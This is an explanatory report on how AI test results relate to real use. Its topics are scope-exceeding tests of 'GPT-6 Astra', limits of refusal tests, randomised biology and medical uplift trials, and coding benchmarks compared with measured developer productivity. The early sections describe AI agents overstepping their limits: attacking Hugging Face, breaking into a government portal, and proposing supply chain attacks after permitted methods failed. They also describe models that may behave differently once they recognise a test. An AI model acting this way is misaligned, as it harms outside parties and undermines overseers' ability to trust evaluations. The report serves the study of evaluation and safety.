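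OpenAI's own tests had ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order. At launch, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket complains that the launch announcement left out the less favourable results of independent tests, though OpenAI did describe them in the accompanying system card.

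Both rankings could be right. A model may respect a boundary clearly marked in its instructions and still cross a vaguer one, especially when permitted methods have failed. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that, in AISI's simulation, Astra proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts. How often a model leaves its scope therefore means little without a description of the situation.

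### Why refusal tests miss this

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. They would have revealed little about the Hugging Face attack, because it began with a legitimate request from OpenAI for its agents to exploit test programs. The harm came from steps the agents took days later.

Anthropic criticised refusal rates and single-prompt tests in a research paper published on 13 November. According to Business Standard, one objection is that a model can score well by refusing too much. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a refusal test, but it fails a person in distress who needs a kind reply and directions to human help. Another is that a model may refuse at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. In Anthropic's example, a user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a widowed relative, and each question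 looks harmless by itself.

Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving its scope at each step, a test of single steps will rarely catch it, but over 1,000 independent steps the agent has a 63% chance of leaving its scope at least once.

Anthropic recommends that a second model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation. This is a better test for gradual persuasion. To catch the kind of conduct seen in July, the simulation would also need tools, reachable targets outside the agent's scope, and a task that the agent can't easily finish by permitted means. AISI's Astra test had much of this.

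Longer tests are harder to grade, so testers often use another model as the judge. Anthropic warns that such judges can overlook harmful content or favour models from the same company. A judge may also rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if the rest is harmful. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

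### When a model recognises the test

UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra result, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. Agents can learn a lot about where they are. In an experiment the institute published in April, an open-source agent in an isolated test environment identified UK AISI by name and inferred who a human operator was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

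If a model recognises that it is in a simulation, the test could overstate or understate how often it would attack in a real situation. Suppose a model recognises the simulation in 60% of runs and takes the rest to be real. If it treats the runs it recognises as a game and attacks in 40% of them, but attacks in only 5% of the others, testers will see a rate of 26%, about five times its rate in real situations. If it instead attacks in 5% of the runs it recognises and 40% of the others, testers will see 19%, less than half its rate in real situations.

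Testers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test, and compare its behaviour in runs with and without such remarks. This works only if the model writes down what it has noticed. AISI had raw evidence from its own July incident and still could not determine how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people.

Agents that know they are being tested can still harm outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer to grade them, and in some of their reasoning they identified the company's systems as real and outside the task.

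### From test rates to ordinary use

AISI measured Astra's 29.2% on a difficult hacking task, with the public version's cyber classifiers switched off. Most users don't give Astra such a task, so the figure does not estimate how often it attacks strangers during ordinary work. In the Hugging Face case, the agents also ran without the system prompts and review systems of OpenAI's products. OpenAI's report concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe, but the company is judging its own product, and guardrails that detect an attack may not stop it in time.

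The test conditions are closer to those inside AI companies, where researchers run capable models with fewer safeguards. The real attacks in July happened in such settings. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Help Net Security lists that break-in among the incidents that happened during testing. After its own incident, AISI said there was no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. For now, the rates from these tests are more relevant to the safety of AI companies' internal work than to the safety of their public products.

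Users would learn more from a test based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI describes one simulation that used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Even if testers saw no serious violation in 54,000 independent tasks, the true rate could be about one in 18,000, or more than 50 per million tasks.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A conduct test can be useful for a release decision even if the model misbehaves at a different rate in ordinary use. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to the kind of conduct AISI had seen in its simulation. A cyber capability score could not have shown that the model exceeded its instructions, although it could have justified tighter limits on who got access.

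OpenAI had to decide whether the failures it had already seen in GPT-6.1 Astra were acceptable, which did not require knowing how often the model would exceed its scope when customers used it. A bad result is stronger evidence for such a decision than a good one, because it shows that the model does exceed its scope in at least one situation. A good result may only mean that the testers tried the wrong situations or that the model recognised the test. Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test did not rule out the attacks that AISI observed.

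OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. After AISI published its December results, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards make it harder for users to get help with an attack, but they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its scope better than GPT-6.1 Astra did. Determining that would require results for both models on the tests that stopped the earlier release.

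## Laboratory novices and patients: randomised trials of people using models

The agents in the July incidents acted on their own. When someone uses a model for help with laboratory work or a sudden headache, the model mostly gives advice, and the person has to ask a useful question, judge the answer and act on it. Researchers can measure how much the model helps by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without it. Two large randomised trials, one on laboratory work and one on medical self-assessment, found that people gained much less from the models than test scores had suggested.

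### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the concern about novices and biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark on laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need images (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except language models and colleagues.

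Experts average about 22% under these rules. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports 56% for that model and 57% for Mythos Preview.

The models are clearly ahead on such questions, but the strict marking makes the gap look wider than it is. Suppose a question has six statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If errors are independent, she gets the whole question right about 22% of the time, while a model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time gets it right about 57% of the time. The model's score is about two and a half times hers, although its accuracy on each statement is only 13 percentage points higher.

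The VCT also does not distinguish between the two Mythos models, although an outside panel of biological defence specialists found Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview. It tests only knowledge, and a person who knows why a cell culture has died may still be unable to keep one alive.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models help people do laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without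 safety classifiers, so refusals should have had little effect on the result.

All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks, they then worked alone with non-pathogenic materials on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

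The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other results slightly favour the models. The group with models had higher success rates than the internet group on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the model group reached the step.

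Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models raise a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that models help at all.

The cell culture result needs some caution because the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. The difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but the chance that at least one of four independent tests would reach that level by luck is about 10%. Even so, the shorter time to success and the progress through intermediate steps make a small real benefit more likely than not.

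### What the null result can exclude

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit on the core tasks. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, b is 0.84. If models doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 320 people per group. Hong and colleagues planned a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. That lowers a to 1.64 and the number needed to about 250 per group, more than three times as many as they had.

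The researchers calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

The trial does exclude a very large benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The pooled estimate happens to have the same upper limit.) A gain of more than about seven percentage points is hard to reconcile with the result.

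Forecasters had expected a larger gain. Before the results were public, biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have finished, rather than the four who did. A member of the trial team wrote in a METR post (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

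### Newer models and better-trained users

The participants used models from mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available only from day 28. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but frequently suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. A newer model that makes fewer such errors could remove this obstacle, but the trial can't show how much difference that would make.

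Better-trained users might also have done better with the same models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the cause. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit from more use.

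The participants also had only eight weeks and could not study at home, limits that a determined person would not face. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because it supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the tasks into one project. Its success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many novices could make a virus by themselves. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case for the most capable models.

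Larger and more frequent trials would help, but they are slow. A team of four spent more than a year setting this one up, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates for two biology benchmarks, the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks used at each release still mean what people take them to mean.

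### Other studies of uplift in biology

Studies that measure written answers have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered questions from several benchmarks, including the VCT, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 novices could program, and most of them did one longer task each.

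Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four benchmarks that experts had taken. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models belonged to the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so their age can't explain why the effect was so much larger. The measured outcome was much closer to what the models do well. A novice who copied a model's answers would have scored about as high as the model, and models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that novices can obtain expert-level answers, but much less evidence about what they can do with those answers.

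| Study | What novices had to do | Success with models, as a multiple of success without |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | complete three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | complete a typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | solve biology problems at a computer | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Some of the difference comes from the internet group's success rates. More than half of that group succeeded at cell culture, so a model could have raised that rate by a factor of at most 1.8. The group's rate on the core tasks was low enough to leave plenty of room for a fourfold gain.

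Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports another large effect on written plans. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The article also quotes AISI's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That alone doesn't establish uplift, because some people succeed without a model, including five in Active Site's internet group.

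A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared the bench work of five novices who had a reasoning model with that of five who did not. With groups this small, even four successes against one would arise by luck about 10% of the time. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows. Active Site's trial could hardly test that, because it admitted only novices.

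### Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

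In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said this was difficult to establish with full confidence. It judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The last two judgements are compatible because a model can speed up a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them.

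The evidence closest to CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without such a specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

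Six teams are too few to show this convincingly. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without specialists would take the top two places 20% of the time. If each specialist team were instead twice as likely as each non-specialist team to win any given place, this would still happen about 8% of the time. The result is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely under Anthropic's reading as under this alternative. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift directly. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tried to produce them without it.

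Anthropic also used expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, and ran two small uplift trials. In one, five teams developed plans for a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. The other compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Automated tests included an RNA design task on which Mythos 5 did better than most of the 57 skilled humans who took part.

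Two weaknesses counted most against CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to continue with a flawed plan even after it had identified the flaw. Anthropic also gave less weight to strong test results because, in its experience, AI performs worse in real work than on well-specified tasks. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release.

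Active Site's trial gives little reason to doubt Anthropic's warning about well-resourced actors. Many novices failed because they lacked bench skills or could not recognise a wrong answer, and an expert team has people with both abilities. Anthropic's testers also found that more knowledgeable users got more help from the model.

The trial is more relevant to CB-1, because its participants resembled the people that threshold describes. But it used models about a year older, and Anthropic applied CB-1 by default because there was no compelling evidence against it. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the successor model, Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

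### Members of the public with medical questions

The medical trial was much larger and tested a legitimate use. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms and circumstances and imagined being that patient. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

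Researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, most often an internet search. The trial ran from August to October 2024. All three models are now old, and none is a reasoning model of the kind developers have released since.

When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

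The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with models, and it was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between a 46% chance and a 33% chance.

The participants received £2.25 each and were not ill. A person with real symptoms might try harder, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios mostly covered common conditions, which people may already know something about or can easily look up, so a model might help more with rare ones.

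Other studies cited by Bean and colleagues suggest that expertise doesn't always enable people to use AI well. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it. In another, doctors who used a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than doctors who didn't. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Whether other tests predicted the medical result

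The researchers tested whether a benchmark could have revealed the problem, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores on the questions for a scenario were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

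This tests predictive validity across scenarios. With only three models, the trial can't show whether models with higher MedQA scores generally give users better results. The models' ranking also changed from one measure to another. Command R+ was the least likely to name a relevant condition when given the full scenario, but the most likely to mention one in conversation with a participant. The differences between models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

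Simulated users did little better at predicting how real people would perform. The researchers ran 300 conversations in which another language model played the patient and asked for advice. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly, choosing the right action in either all ten conversations or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

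When simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing an action on one scenario than on another, real people scored only two to three points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

Newer models may imitate patients more realistically. Until someone shows that they do, there is reason to be cautious about the method Anthropic recommended in November for testing harmful conversations, in which a second model plays the user. The method is much more reliable for testing whether a model will eventually give a harmful reply, because the reply is itself the result, than for measuring results that depend on what a real person does next.

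### Where the help was lost

In the medical trial, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. The researchers read 30 of these conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In nine of those, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms, though a doctor would have asked for them.

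Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer, which about halved the success rate again. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39% were right, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

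The laboratory novices also struggled to judge what a model told them, but in their case the problem was more often the model's answer itself. Someone who has never assembled DNA is unlikely to notice that a suggested sequence is wrong. Even when the advice was correct, the novices still had to learn to carry it out by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because handling cells without contaminating them is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

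Better models will probably reduce these losses by different amounts. Higher accuracy should help most with the DNA work. Patients may gain more from a model that asks about missing symptoms and gives one clear recommendation, abilities that exam scores don't measure. Losses from poor manual skill will shrink most slowly, unless models become good at watching someone work and correcting them.

A future laboratory trial could separate some of these causes by adding a third group, in which each novice works with someone who is experienced with language models but has no training in biology. If that group did much better than novices using a model alone, the main obstacle would be getting good answers out of the model. If it did no better, the obstacle would more likely be the quality of the answers or the lab work itself.

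## Coding benchmarks compared with measured software work

The trials in biology and medicine each tested a few models on a few tasks. There is far more evidence for software, because coding benchmark scores go back years and development platforms record what programmers write, submit and release.

### How SWE-bench marks a solution

The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. Each problem comes from a real repository, the stored code and history of a software project. Someone reported a fault or asked for a feature, and a developer dealt with it in a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before merging it into the main version. The model receives the text of the report or request and the code as it stood before the developer's change, and has to write its own change.

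The model gets credit only if its fix passes every test in two sets, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fix works. The second passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the change has not broken anything else. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 problems, in August 2024, after three engineers had checked each of 1,699 candidates.

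Nobody reads the model's code as part of the marking, so a change can pass even if it is hard to maintain or ignores the project's conventions. Most of the problems would take an engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI. Each starts from a written report, whereas a professional often has to find out what users need before writing any code.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test requires a function to be named "get_annotation", so a correct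 fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, one problem's description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that models often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the whole set. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The audit did not check the problems that o3 solved reliably for the opposite flaw, tests that accept bad solutions.

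OpenAI also found contamination. On one problem, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. Overly strict tests lower scores, so the net error is unknown.

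OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken in one review, and engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken in a separate review.

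A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks to be sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests could explain up to about 69 of these, since that is the number of tasks whose main fault was that an incomplete fix could pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults, such as requirements that the model was never told about. The model may have guessed those requirements or seen the solution in training, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

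### Whether maintainers would merge the code

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 problems and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

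METR used that 68% as a baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged as submitted. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

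The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* goes too far in saying that maintainers would "never" merge these changes, because the models had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on whether the gap is growing or shrinking is weak.

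### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A company cares less about whether a model can finish a task alone than about how much faster its developers work with it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports on randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an early autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

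In METR's own trial, which used more advanced tools, tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), experienced developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. At the time, the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

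Dubach notes in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that experienced developers working on their own projects thought AI had made them 20% faster. In fact, the tools had not saved them time. The researchers used screen recordings to label the time developers spent waiting for the AI, reading its output and cleaning up its code, none of which SWE-bench counts.

### The follow-up trial

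METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero effect. The change from 19% slower in the first trial to 18% faster in the second still suggests real progress, because some of the same developers took part in both.

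METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

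Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three, which saves 27.5% overall. If she keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up at about 6%, or 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and developers. The analyst chose assumptions that favour a large effect, so the 20% illustrates how much of a speed-up selection could hide and is not a best guess. Developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value the tools, but the first trial showed that developers can value a tool that slows them down.

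### A company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to agree to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year.

Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. These counts include pull requests that were not merged. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer (including engineers who submitted none), rose 2.31-fold.

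Both figures combine the effect of AI with that of anything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate was an increase of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These methods may understate an effect that grows with use, but their results leave the size of the gain quite uncertain.

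The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, AI tools tend to write wordier code, so longer changes may not contain more useful work. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. This may help explain the result of METR's first trial, in which experienced developers worked on their own established projects.

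Reviewers could not keep up with the total number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a change can be badly written, like many that METR's maintainers rejected, without anyone having to reverse it.

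Review is often missing in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment.

He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. The firm set no limits on AI spending, and its tool costs per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

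### From commits to releases and downloads

A merged change is still not a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and measured the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For "sync" agents, which write code while the developer supervises, the gains shrank at almost every step:

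| What the study counts | Increase after adopting a sync agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 26% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 20% |

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* gives the study's headline gains as up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases. The 180% is the combined increase in commits from autocomplete, sync agents and "async" agents, which work unsupervised. The 30% excludes async agents because they can't publish releases themselves. With just autocomplete and sync agents, commits rose by about 140%, still much more than the 30% rise in releases.

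These percentages average each developer's own change, so going from one commit a week to three counts as much as going from 100 to 300. Sync agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so total output grew less than the averages suggest. The figure for releases covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. It also varies by product, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for the other two.

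Some of the increase in commits may have happened anyway, since people often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Adopters of Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of sync agents.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 by April 2026. But in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, use of each month's new apps, measured by their total ratings or downloads in the first three months, stayed flat or fell. This measure leaves out existing apps that AI helped to improve and software that companies write for themselves.

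The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that few of the extra apps are finding users. That may be too pessimistic, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third. People also have limited time for apps, so even good new ones may mostly take users from each other.

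### Why a gain in coding shrinks

Writing code is only one stage of making software. If it takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, while the other stages stay the same, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a release takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding. If coding becomes three times as fast, it takes 13.3 days and the release takes 73.3, so the whole process is 1.36 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 days would remain, and the process would be only 1.67 times as fast.

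Faster coding can also slow the other stages, for example by producing more code to review. If review used to take 20 of those 60 days and now takes 30, the release takes 83.3 days and the speed-up falls to 1.2. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from start to finish than similar ones without AI.

The formula describes how long one release takes. When different people write and review at the same time, the slowest stage limits the number of releases. A team that writes 10 changes a week and can review 12 will complete only 20% more changes if its coding speed triples, unless it reviews each change less carefully.

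Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula for how an increase passes from one stage to the next:

growth at the next stage = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

A is the factor by which the earlier stage grew, θ is how strongly the next stage depends on it, and σ is how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as the simple one above. The best fit to the autocomplete data was a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25. With those values, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

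Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%. Applied stage by stage, the formula predicts that this would raise releases by 9%, close to the measured 10%. The researchers chose the formula's two values to match these same results, so the close fit is limited evidence for the formula, which they also treat as a simplification. It still helps explain one difference between the tools. Sync agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code, probably because they help with those later stages directly.

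### Direction, size and timing

Over time, higher scores coincided with larger gains. METR's returning developers went from being slower with AI to probably being faster with it, and Demirer and colleagues found larger effects from agents than from autocomplete. But a high score did not guarantee a gain. In early 2025, models that could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified slowed experienced developers down, while a much older autocomplete tool had helped developers at large companies. The kind of work and the age of the code seem to matter at least as much as the score.

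Benchmark scores were a poor guide to the size of the effect on software work. The measured gains range from a few per cent in METR's second trial to a doubling at one enthusiastic company, and they depend heavily on which stage of the work the researchers measured. An 80% score on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that a model can take over 80% of a developer's work, or even that maintainers would accept 80% of its fixes.

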